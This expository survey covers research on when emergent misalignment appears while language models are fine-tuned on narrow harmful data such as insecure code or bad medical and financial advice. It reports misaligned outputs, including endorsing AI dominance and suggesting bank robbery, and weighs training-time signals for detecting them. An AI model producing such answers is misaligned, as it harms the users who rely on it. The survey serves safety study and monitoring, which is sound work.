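# Developmental interpretability tools for locating phase transitions in misalignment fine-tuning

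## Background: misalignment fine-tuning, checkpoints and developmental interpretability

Researchers who study harmful behaviour in language models sometimes produce it on purpose. They take a model that answers safely, train it a little further on a narrow set of harmful examples, and save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the model acquires a disposition to give harmful answers. Researchers want to know at which checkpoint that disposition formed, and whether it formed suddenly or gradually.

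The obvious way to date the onset of misalignment is to question every checkpoint and count the harmful answers. This takes a lot of compute, and it detects a change in the model only once the change affects its answers. Developmental interpretability, a research programme on how structure forms inside neural networks during training, measures the parameters directly. Whether those measurements can date the onset of misalignment is an open question.

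### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The model became broadly misaligned on questions that had nothing to do with code, a result that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe and reproduce in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, mention endorsements of AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or faulty examples is called emergent misalignment.

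Training on vulnerable code alone does not seem to be enough to cause emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also causes misalignment. For health and seven other subjects, Wang and colleagues had a model write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made GPT-4o misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The misalignment can spread to unrelated topics. One model trained only on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Some datasets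 built to cause misalignment do not, however. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models on one such dataset, number sequences with sinister associations, and the models stayed aligned.

Researchers call a small, deliberately misaligned model of this kind a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit fly. Such models are useful because the experimenter controls the data, can repeat the run, and knows that the misalignment is there. The practical worry is that developers routinely use narrow fine-tuning to prepare models for use, and cannot guarantee that their data contain no harmful examples.

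A model organism also allows a matched benign run, which is a second fine-tune with the same settings and similar data but harmless answers. Matching the data is hard. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between harmful and safe financial advice and at first found that about 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, which then survived a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the team equalised the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. If a benign control differs from the harmful data in length or another surface feature, the two runs can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to harm.

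### Loss, checkpoints and adapters

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make a target answer more probable given a prompt. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so it falls as the target becomes more probable. The gradient is the vector of the loss's rates of change with respect to each trainable parameter, and each training step moves the parameters roughly against it. The gradient norm is the length of this vector, so a large norm means that the loss is locally steep.

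Any training run already produces both numbers. Neither measures misalignment, since the loss tracks the narrow task and a model can learn that task long before it becomes harmful elsewhere. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), on average 93% of the task learning came before misalignment appeared.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one step of training. Rao and colleagues saved one every 5 steps, and Nghiem and colleagues saved one every 10. Analysis of the checkpoints cannot locate a change more precisely than the interval between them.

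Most of these experiments leave the original weights alone. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it. The layer then computes with $W + \Delta W$, where

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r is small. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is fixed. Together, $B$ and $A$ form the LoRA adapter. A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-16 adapter holds 131,072. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Nghiem and colleagues used rank 16 and $\alpha = 64$ on two of the matrices in each attention layer (the part of the network that moves information between tokens).

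Rao and colleagues, following an earlier model organism, also reduced the fine-tune to a single rank-1 adapter with $\alpha = 256$. Here $B$ is one column $b$ and $A$ is one row $a$, so for an input $x$ the adapter adds $256\,(a \cdot x)\,b$ to the layer's output. The adapter shifts the output along the same line for every input, and only the size and sign of the shift vary. These two vectors contain everything the fine-tune changed, so a researcher can follow the whole change from checkpoint to checkpoint.

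Researchers can also study a network's activations instead of its weights. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given token, and an activation direction is a vector in the space of those numbers. Some directions correspond to traits such as harmlessness. A researcher who has such a trait direction can measure how far each checkpoint's activations have moved along it.

### How the misalignment rate is scored

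Rao and colleagues asked the model eight harmless, open-ended questions and sampled 50 answers to each, for a total of 400 answers per evaluation. A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and, separately, on coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50. The coherence cut-off excludes gibberish, because fine-tuning can break a model without making it misaligned. Askin and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to a broader set of 240 prompts and checked their judge against human labels.

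The misalignment rate is the share of answers that are coherent but that the judge scores as misaligned. Papers differ on the denominator. Nghiem and colleagues discard incoherent answers, refusals and code before computing the share, while Askin and colleagues compute it over all answers. If 100 of 400 answers are incoherent and 21 of the rest are misaligned, the rate is 7% when the incoherent answers are discarded and 5.25% when they are kept. Nghiem and colleagues label a checkpoint dangerous above 6%, so the choice of denominator would decide the label here. Discarding first is safer for comparing a series of checkpoints, because otherwise a model that becomes less coherent can appear to become less misaligned.

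Behavioural onset is the first checkpoint where the misalignment rate exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Its location is uncertain because the rate is estimated from a sample of answers. With 400 independent answers and a true rate of 6%, the standard error of the rate is about 1.2 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because 50 answers to the same question are not independent evidence about the model's general disposition.

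The rate also depends on the prompts and on how misalignment is defined. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a stricter definition, which required malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count. Askin and colleagues found higher rates on prompts that leave more room for an answer that is both coherent and harmful. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal with StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment appears mainly in harmful answers to innocent questions, so testing whether a model refuses harmful requests can miss it.

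### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Writers on these experiments often say that misalignment arrives in a phase transition, meaning a change within a short stretch of training. The term does not specify what changes. One reader commenting on *Announcing Timaeus*, the launch post of a research organisation in this field, complained about this and asked authors to say whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise.

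A phase transition in behaviour is a sharp rise in the misalignment rate over a few checkpoints. The scoring cut-off can produce one even when the answers change gradually. If answers scoring below 30 for alignment count as misaligned, and the typical score falls steadily from 35 to 25, the misalignment rate jumps as the score passes 30.

In parameters or representations, a phase transition means that the weights or activations change direction quickly, for instance when a rank-1 adapter rotates to a new direction. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition of what it calls a dynamical transition. The training run spends time near one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and later arrives near another without visiting a third in between. On the loss curve this often looks like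 a plateau followed by a drop.

The remaining sense, a phase transition in the Bayesian posterior, comes from statistics and occurs as the number of data points grows, with no training run involved. The posterior gives every parameter setting a probability given the data seen so far. With few data points, it can favour a region of simple settings that fit rather badly. As data accumulate, it starts to favour a region of more complex settings because their better fit outweighs their added complexity, and most of the probability moves there around some critical number of examples.

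A transition in one sense can occur without a transition in another. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also cause large changes in a model's activations. Rao and colleagues found that abrupt changes in the adapter's direction did not consistently match changes in the misalignment rate. Chen and colleagues found that the posterior can shift without a matching shift during training, using a tiny network whose weight vectors form regular polygons. Theory predicted that the posterior would shift from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points, and sampling showed the shift between 600 and 700, but none of their training runs changed from pentagon to hexagon.

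They do conjecture, in the other direction, that when a training run makes a dynamical transition, a Bayesian transition between the same two regions underlies it. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw in the toy network and was inconclusive for two.

### Developmental interpretability and singular learning theory

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) sets out a programme for studying how a network's structure forms during training. Mechanistic interpretability, the older approach, usually looks for features and circuits in a finished network. The programme's modest aims are to detect when the structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and so identify when and where to apply other interpretability tools. Its ambitious aim is for developers to stop a training run when they see dangerous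 capabilities or misaligned values begin to form.

Timaeus, the organisation behind much of this work, acknowledged in its review of 2024 that development can be studied with behavioural tests alone. Its own measurements come from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings describe different models, but in neural networks many settings produce exactly the same behaviour. In a LoRA adapter, for example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The amount of this redundancy, called degeneracy, differs from one solution to another, and the theory describes how a Bayesian learner trades it off against accuracy. The theory's main practical product is the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how complex a network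 is near its current parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists applications of this and related measures to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but none to a misalignment fine-tune.

The theory is about posteriors, but a fine-tune is a single path through parameter space. Hoogland and colleagues argued that the two are related because the shape of the loss governs both, but they left the precise relation to be worked out. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a co-author of that post, told Filan in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the step from one to the other has no rigorous justification yet. Large models rarely show plateaus in their loss, and Murfet guessed that this is because they learn many things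 at once, so the loss keeps falling as one skill improves while another is at a turning point. If he is right, transitions in a large model are mostly confined to some of the weights and some kinds of data, and a single number for the whole network could easily miss them.

Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways in which the programme might fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually. Transitions might be too frequent for anyone to identify the significant ones, or so large that each involved most of the network. Vanessa Kosoy, in a largely favourable review, doubted that transitions should be the central focus and preferred generalisation, meaning how a trained model behaves on inputs it has not seen. John Wentworth thought Hoogland and colleagues had understated their case, because slow changes give an observer time to extrapolate, while extrapolation fails when changes are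 sudden. His argument applies to misalignment fine-tuning only if the misaligned disposition forms suddenly. If it builds up over the whole run, there may be no transition to detect.

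## When misalignment appears during fine-tuning, and whether it appears suddenly

The best-known evidence that misalignment forms suddenly comes from Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned models with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter in 2025. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that, in their experiments, the adapter learned its misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps in models of several families and sizes.

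This claim links a phase transition in the parameters to one in behaviour. Truong refers to misaligned behaviour in one passage and to its "scaling behaviour" in another, so it is unclear whether the misalignment rate itself jumped at the step where the adapter changed direction.

### Measuring how sharply an adapter turns

Rao and colleagues looked for the turn with a measure they took from Turner and colleagues. Let $v_t$ be one of the adapter's two vectors at training step $t$. Subtract $v_t$ from the vector five steps earlier and from the vector five steps later, then take the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

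$$c_t = \frac{(v_{t-5} - v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5} - v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-5} - v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+5} - v_t\rVert}.$$

Both differences start from the adapter's current position, so one points back to its previous position and the other points ahead to its next one. Suppose the adapter has moved from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. If it continues straight to $(2,0)$, the differences are $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, which point in opposite directions, so $c_t = -1$. If it turns at a right angle to $(1,1)$, then $c_t = 0$. If it goes back to $(0,0)$, then $c_t = +1$. On a plot of $c_t$ over training, a sharp turn appears as an upward spike.

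The measure misses slow turns. Suppose the adapter turns steadily through 90° over 100 steps. Neighbouring five-step stretches then differ in direction by only 4.5°, so $c_t$ is $-0.997$, almost the same as the $-1$ for a straight line. A window of 50 steps instead of five would give $-0.71$. The absence of a spike therefore rules out an abrupt rotation but not one that takes a hundred steps.

Noise causes the opposite problem, because it can raise $c_t$ when nothing has turned. Suppose each five-step movement is a steady drift of length $s$ plus fresh random noise of length $\sigma$. In a space of thousands of dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to the drift and to earlier noise, so

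$$c_t \approx -\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

When the noise is as large as the drift, $c_t$ is about $-0.5$, and it approaches 0 as the drift shrinks. If the adapter stops drifting and jitters around a fixed point, $c_t$ rises to about $+0.5$. A spike can therefore mean that the adapter changed direction or that it stalled. Rao and colleagues excluded points where the difference vectors were shorter than 0.0035, which removes the smallest movements but does not fully distinguish a change of direction from a stall.

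### The attempt to reproduce the turn

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Training ran in three phases of about 700 steps each, either on risky, safe, then risky answers or on safe, risky, then safe answers. Some runs used a single rank-1 adapter, while others used rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices and half the learning rate.

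In the first risky phase of a rank-1 run, $c_t$ spiked near step 200. The two later phases had many peaks and troughs but no comparable spike. The peaks and troughs grew larger from phase to phase and appeared whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues also found no match between the spike and the misalignment rate, and concluded that the adapter's rotation does not reliably mark the onset of misalignment.

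That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment curve that Rao and colleagues compare it with comes from the rank-32 adapters. The two settings also differ in scaling factor, learning rate and the number of matrices trained, so there is no reason to expect misalignment at the same step in both. Rao and colleagues also scored the rank-1 model's answers. They write that its misalignment rate shot up as soon as training on risky advice began, which suggests a rise before step 200, but they don't give the step.

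The behavioural measurements may also be too sparse. Rao and colleagues had a checkpoint for every five steps but scored only every 25th checkpoint, which, taken literally, means one score every 125 steps. They also mention a score at step 5 of the safe phase, so the spacing may have varied. If the spacing was 125 steps around the spike, the nearest scores were at steps 125 and 250, and a jump in harmful answers at step 140 would look the same as one at step 200.

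The absence of a spike in the second risky phase is also ambiguous. It counts against the claim only if the model became misaligned again in that phase, which it did not do with the original data, before the team equalised the answer lengths. The difference in answer lengths cannot explain the earlier spike, though, because the model had seen only risky answers by then.

Rao and colleagues have shown that the direction of an adapter's vectors can oscillate considerably without any obvious link to alignment, and they report the same oscillations in the rank-32 runs. They have not shown that rotation and misalignment occur separately within a single run. A proper test would score the rank-1 model's answers every few steps before and after the rotation.

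### The gradient norm as an early signal

In 2025, Arnold and Lörch studied when emergent misalignment appears during fine-tuning. They used order parameters, a physics term for quantities that take different values before and after a phase transition. Their order parameters were plain-English descriptions of the model's answers. According to Truong, they found that behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, so the peak could serve as an early warning. Truong doesn't say how many steps later the change came.

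Second-hand accounts of this study also differ on whether the changes happen together. Truong says the order parameters change at the same time, while *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that Arnold and Lörch found alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. In that account, alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour. If so, most of what changes during such a fine-tune is not misalignment, and a measure that responds to the largest change would probably give the wrong time for when misalignment appears.

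Rao and colleagues looked for a gradient-norm peak too, but found no clear one in the rank-32 run, apart from a spike near step 200 that they call spurious. Oddly, the rank-1 adapter also appeared to turn near step 200, in a separate run with a different learning rate. Something the two runs had in common, such as the order of the training examples, might have caused both spikes. A matched benign run with the questions in the same order would help test this, because a spike that also appeared there could not be due to harmful content.

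They also found smaller gradient norms in the safe phase than in the risky phases, and suggest that the model may resist misalignment and so need larger updates. Answer length is a simpler possible explanation, because averaging the loss over a longer answer tends to cancel more of the noise in the gradient. If these norms come from the data with unequal answer lengths, the difference may have little to do with harm.

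### When the answers change

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* has the broadest evidence on when misaligned behaviour appears. It covers 12 open models fine-tuned on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Most of these models were trained twice, with different random seeds, and each run had a matched benign run on secure code. To test a model, the experimenters had it complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and a judge scored the 720 completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A checkpoint counted as safe if the insecure model's average score did not differ significantly from its benign counterpart's.

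Seven of 23 runs ended in emergent misalignment. For those seven, the experimenters recorded the last safe checkpoint and how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Last safe step (of about 40) | Model | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 93.3% |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 100% |
| 12 | Qwen3-235B, second run | 75.1% |
| 24 | Qwen3-235B, first run | 96.6% |
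| 28 | Llama-3.1-70B | 87.2% |
| 32 | Qwen3-30B-Base | 100% |
| 36 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 98.5% |

The last column averages 93%, the figure given earlier. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the skill without measurable misalignment. Misalignment appeared late relative to task learning, but not always late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 was last safe at step 8, a fifth of the way through. In one of its runs, the gap between the insecure and secure models stayed near zero up to that step and then widened sharply. The timing also varies between runs of the same model. With Qwen3-235B, changing the random seed moved it from step 24 to step 12.

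The paper's text describes a checkpoint every five steps, but the steps in its table are all multiples of four, and none is a multiple of five. A spacing of four steps would fit the table. If so, at 128 examples per step, the onset in DeepSeek-V3.1 fell between 1,024 and 1,536 examples.

The experimenters' definition of a safe checkpoint and the way they searched for one also tend to make the onset look late, which inflates the 93%. A non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal a real one. They searched backwards from the end of training and took the first safe checkpoint they met, so a single late checkpoint that happened to score well could cause them to miss several earlier misaligned ones.

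Models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned much earlier. All 12 became misaligned. Eleven were last safe between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. On average, the training loss had completed only 38.6% of its fall by the last safe step. The paper compares this figure with the 93% for code, but the 93% measures skill on held-out coding tasks and the 38.6% measures loss, so the two are not directly comparable, though the step numbers still show a clear contrast. Misalignment probably appeared earlier because reckless medical advice is close in meaning to the test sentences about harm and safety, so learning the task already lowers the alignment score.

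The measured onset of misalignment can depend as much on which bad behaviour the experimenter counts as on the choice of data. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table, the last safe step was 36 for the alignment score but 3 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. By step 3 the model had learned only 5.9% of the task.

A model may also acquire the disposition before it shows in ordinary answers. To test this, the experimenters took models from the last safe checkpoint and gave them hostile system prompts, such as an instruction to be evil. Under three of these prompts, 43–48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's answers were misaligned, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the model trained on secure code, so much of Qwen's misalignment seems to have been in place by that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved differently. Under the "evil"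 prompt, 45% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, which is much closer to the secure-code model's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. The onset of misaligned behaviour therefore gives, at best, the latest time the disposition could have formed, and how much earlier it formed appears to differ between models.

### A finer view of the first steps

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) saved a checkpoint every two steps, which gives the most detailed view of the onset in these studies. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data, each in a normal, mildly corrupted and strongly corrupted version. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice. The scores were averaged without a cut-off, so a scoring threshold cannot be the cause of any jump in them.

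On the corrupted medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and malice from steps 14 to 16. By step 20 the malice score had reached 30.9 with mild corruption and 47.0 with strong corruption, which is a fast rise for runs of more than 400 steps. *Emergent Misalignment* nevertheless concludes in its abstract that misalignment "evolves gradually". That does not fit the malice score in the medical runs, though it may fit the whole sequence from hallucination to malice.

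Park and colleagues propose hallucination as an early warning and put its lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints (36 to 44 steps). Their onset figures, however, imply a lead of only six or seven checkpoints (12 to 14 steps). The order of events seems well supported, but the size of the lead seems uncertain.

The warning also fails in one of the two subjects. On corrupted mathematics, hallucination rose above 60 while malice stayed below 0.75%, so relying on hallucination would have raised a false alarm. The reported onset of malice in mathematics, at steps 160–186, means little because the score stayed near zero. Hallucination may be part of the narrow task here, since a model trained on false medical claims learns to make false claims. The early rise in hallucination would then be another case of a model learning the task before it becomes misaligned.

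### Sudden in steps, smooth in loss

Whether the onset looks sudden also depends on what it is plotted against. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared alignment with training loss for three models and several harmful datasets. In most cases the relation was roughly logarithmic, with each halving of the loss adding about the same amount of misalignment. The plots show final loss, so the points may be separate runs instead of checkpoints along one run. If so, they show how much misalignment accompanies a given loss, but are only indirect evidence of when it appears during training.

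Misalignment can vary smoothly with loss and still appear suddenly during training. If the loss halves twice within ten steps and then levels off, misalignment will also jump within those ten steps. Zhang and colleagues saw the loss drop quickly and then flatten when they trained Microsoft's Phi-4 on risky financial advice. An apparent phase transition in behaviour may therefore only reflect how fast the model learned.

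The logarithm might also help explain why misalignment can appear after a model has learned most of the task. A fall in loss from 1.6 to 0.8 is eight times as large as a later fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but the two are equal on a logarithmic scale. A model could therefore acquire much of its misalignment during the last, small improvements. This is only a conjecture, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* measured task skill on code, while Zhang and colleagues measured loss, mostly on other kinds of data.

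Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could break the link between loss and misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule produced a model that learned the task equally well and was meaningfully better aligned. In this setting, a schedule can probably change when misalignment appears by changing when the loss falls, but misalignment still appears as the loss falls.

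A training constraint can slow the onset of misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 internal features that drive misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added a penalty whenever fine-tuning strengthened them. After one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers were misaligned. A strong penalty kept this figure close to zero for that epoch, but misalignment gradually returned over further epochs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had come to rely on other features. Misalignment can therefore appear gradually even with data that ordinarily cause it within one epoch, and a method that detects only abrupt changes might miss it.

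### How precisely a sample of answers can date the onset

All of these dates depend on samples of answers. With $n$ independent answers and a true misalignment rate $p$, the 95% interval around the measured rate extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

in each direction. For 400 answers and a rate of 6%, that is 2.3 percentage points. A checkpoint that scores 6% could easily have a true rate of 4% or 8%. Halving the interval takes four times as many answers, or 1,600 per checkpoint.

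The resulting error in the onset date depends on how steeply the rate rises. If the rate climbs by one percentage point per step, an error of 2.3 points shifts the estimated onset by about two steps, which is less than the usual gap between checkpoints. If it climbs from 0 to 20% over 400 steps, the same error shifts the estimate by 47 steps. A few hundred answers per checkpoint are therefore enough to date a sudden onset but not a gradual one.

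The formula assumes that answers are independent, but Rao and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of eight questions. Suppose 24 of the 400 answers are misaligned, which is 6%. If three came from each question, the model seems to be slightly misaligned across questions. If all 24 came from one question, the rate is 48% for that question and zero for the other seven. The standard error of the average across questions is then 6 points, as large as the rate itself. The interval of 2.3 points still covers the error for those eight questions, but it reveals very little about innocent questions in general.

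Real questions do differ this much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* put the same kind of questions to GPT-4o after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. The alignment scores differed by 32 points when the question asked for the model's wish, and by 2 points when a user complained about her husband. Zhang and colleagues observed the effect of a small question set directly when they looked for pairs of runs that went against the trend, with the lower-loss run better aligned. The largest such gap was 15.7 points with 24 harmfulness questions and 100 answers to each, but only 2.1 points with 320 questions. Random variation among 2,400 answers could account for only a few points of the larger gap, so most of it must come from the choice of questions. Adding new questions therefore supports a claim about the model's general disposition better than collecting more answers to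 the old ones.

Taking the first checkpoint above a threshold as the onset biases the estimate early, because every extra checkpoint is another chance for a fluke. Suppose the true rate stays at 4% and the threshold is 6%. A sample of 400 independent answers then exceeds the threshold about 2% of the time, and over 20 such checkpoints the chance of at least one false onset is about one in three. Requiring the next checkpoint to exceed the threshold as well cuts that chance below 1%.

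## The local learning coefficient: definition and estimation

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how far the parameters can move from a checkpoint before the loss gets noticeably worse. It depends only on the loss around that checkpoint, so it requires no sampled answers.

### The volume law

Let $w^*$ be a parameter setting at a local minimum of the loss $L$. A nearby setting $w$ has excess loss $K(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$. For a small tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby settings whose excess loss is below $\epsilon$. This volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ in

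$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive integer. The logarithm changes slowly and disappears when $m = 1$, so $\lambda$ does most of the work.

For example, with two parameters and $K = u^2 + v^2$, the settings where $K$ is below the tolerance $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and area $\pi\epsilon$. The area is proportional to $\epsilon^1$, so the exponent $\lambda$ is 1. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller.

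If $K = (u+v)^2$ instead, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The low-loss settings form a strip along the line $u + v = 0$. Its width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and its length does not depend on $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The same cut in tolerance shrinks the area by a factor of only 10.

With a single parameter $u$ and $K = u^4$, the low-loss settings run from $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 makes this interval only 3.2 times shorter.

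The LLC is therefore a kind of effective dimension. In simple cases like these, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a free direction contributes nothing. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda = d/2$, its largest possible value. In terms of information, each halving of the tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the description needed to locate a good enough setting.

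Curvature alone does not determine the local learning coefficient (LLC). The functions $u^4$ and $u^6$ both have zero curvature at their minimum, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6. Hoogland and van Wingerden make this their main objection to older measures of how flat a minimum is in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a 2023 introduction to the method.

The word "complexity" needs some care, though. Lau and colleagues give an example with one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1:

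$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x).$$

Suppose $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a huge random lookup table. At $w = 0$ the model computes the lookup table, and small increases in $w$ hardly change it, so the LLC there is 1/16. At $w = 1$ the model computes the identity function, and the LLC is 1/2. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution. The example was a response to Joar Skalse's objection that a bias towards low LLC does not by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions. Lau and colleagues consider it contrived and suspect that real networks are better behaved, but they have no proof. A rise in the LLC during training means that the current solution occupies less of the nearby parameter space, but it does not show whether the new behaviour is more sophisticated or worse.

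The LLC also depends on the data, because the data determine the loss. The same checkpoint can have one LLC on medical questions and another on code.

### Free energy and the Bayesian phase transition

The LLC matters in Bayesian statistics because it determines which solutions the posterior favours. The posterior weights each parameter setting by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ times its prior probability, where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ data points. Add up this weight over a region around $w^*$, take the logarithm and change its sign, and the result is the region's free energy. A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. For large $n$,

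$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

The volume law explains the second term. With $n$ data points, the posterior puts most of its weight on parameter settings whose excess loss is at most roughly $1/n$. These settings occupy a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that volume is $\lambda \log n$.

Now take two solutions. Solution A is simple but fits a little worse, while solution B has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 10. The difference between their free energies is

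$$F_A - F_B \approx 0.01\,n - 10 \log n.$$

B has more posterior mass when this is positive, which requires $n/\log n > 1{,}000$, or $n$ above about 9,100. For smaller $n$, A has more posterior mass even though B fits better.

The posterior shifts abruptly from A to B as the number of data points grows. The odds in favour of B are $e^{F_A - F_B}$, which is about 1 to 19,000 at 8,000 data points, 1 to 17 at 8,800, 12 to 1 at 9,400, and about 2,700 to 1 at 10,000. This shift is a phase transition in the posterior, and it occurs even though neither solution changes.

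The critical number is approximate because the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, including a constant that depends on the prior. If that constant differed by 5 between the two solutions, the critical number would shift by about 560 data points. The critical number is also sensitive to the loss gap, and would be near 19,800 if the gap were 0.005.

This does not show that a network trained by gradient descent makes the same switch. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, but still describes its connection to the stages of gradient training as conjectural. The $n$ in the formula counts data points, not training steps, so 9,100 is not a step number.

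### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly for a network with billions of parameters. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator that instead moves the parameters around near the checkpoint at random, in a controlled way, and measures the average increase in loss.

The experimenter starts by choosing a checkpoint $w^*$ and a dataset, then defines the localized posterior

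$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss. The localization strength $\gamma$ acts like a spring that holds the parameters near the checkpoint. After drawing $T$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_T$ from this distribution, the experimenter averages their excess loss and multiplies by $n\beta$:

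$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta}{T}\,(K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_T),$$

where $K_t$ is the loss at $w_t$ minus the loss at the checkpoint, both measured on the chosen dataset. If $n\beta = 30$ and the loss rises by 0.5 on average, the estimate is 15.

The volume law explains why the estimator multiplies the average excess loss by $n\beta$. If the volume below excess loss $K$ grows as $K^\lambda$, the amount of parameter space at excess loss close to $K$ is proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta K}$. The average of $K$ under the product is exactly $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$. This derivation ignores the logarithmic factor in the volume law and the localizing term, whose strength is $\gamma$. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localizing term does not change the result under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but they have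 not proved it.

Drawing the settings is the expensive part. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from the checkpoint, each step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma(w^* - w)\right] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi.$$

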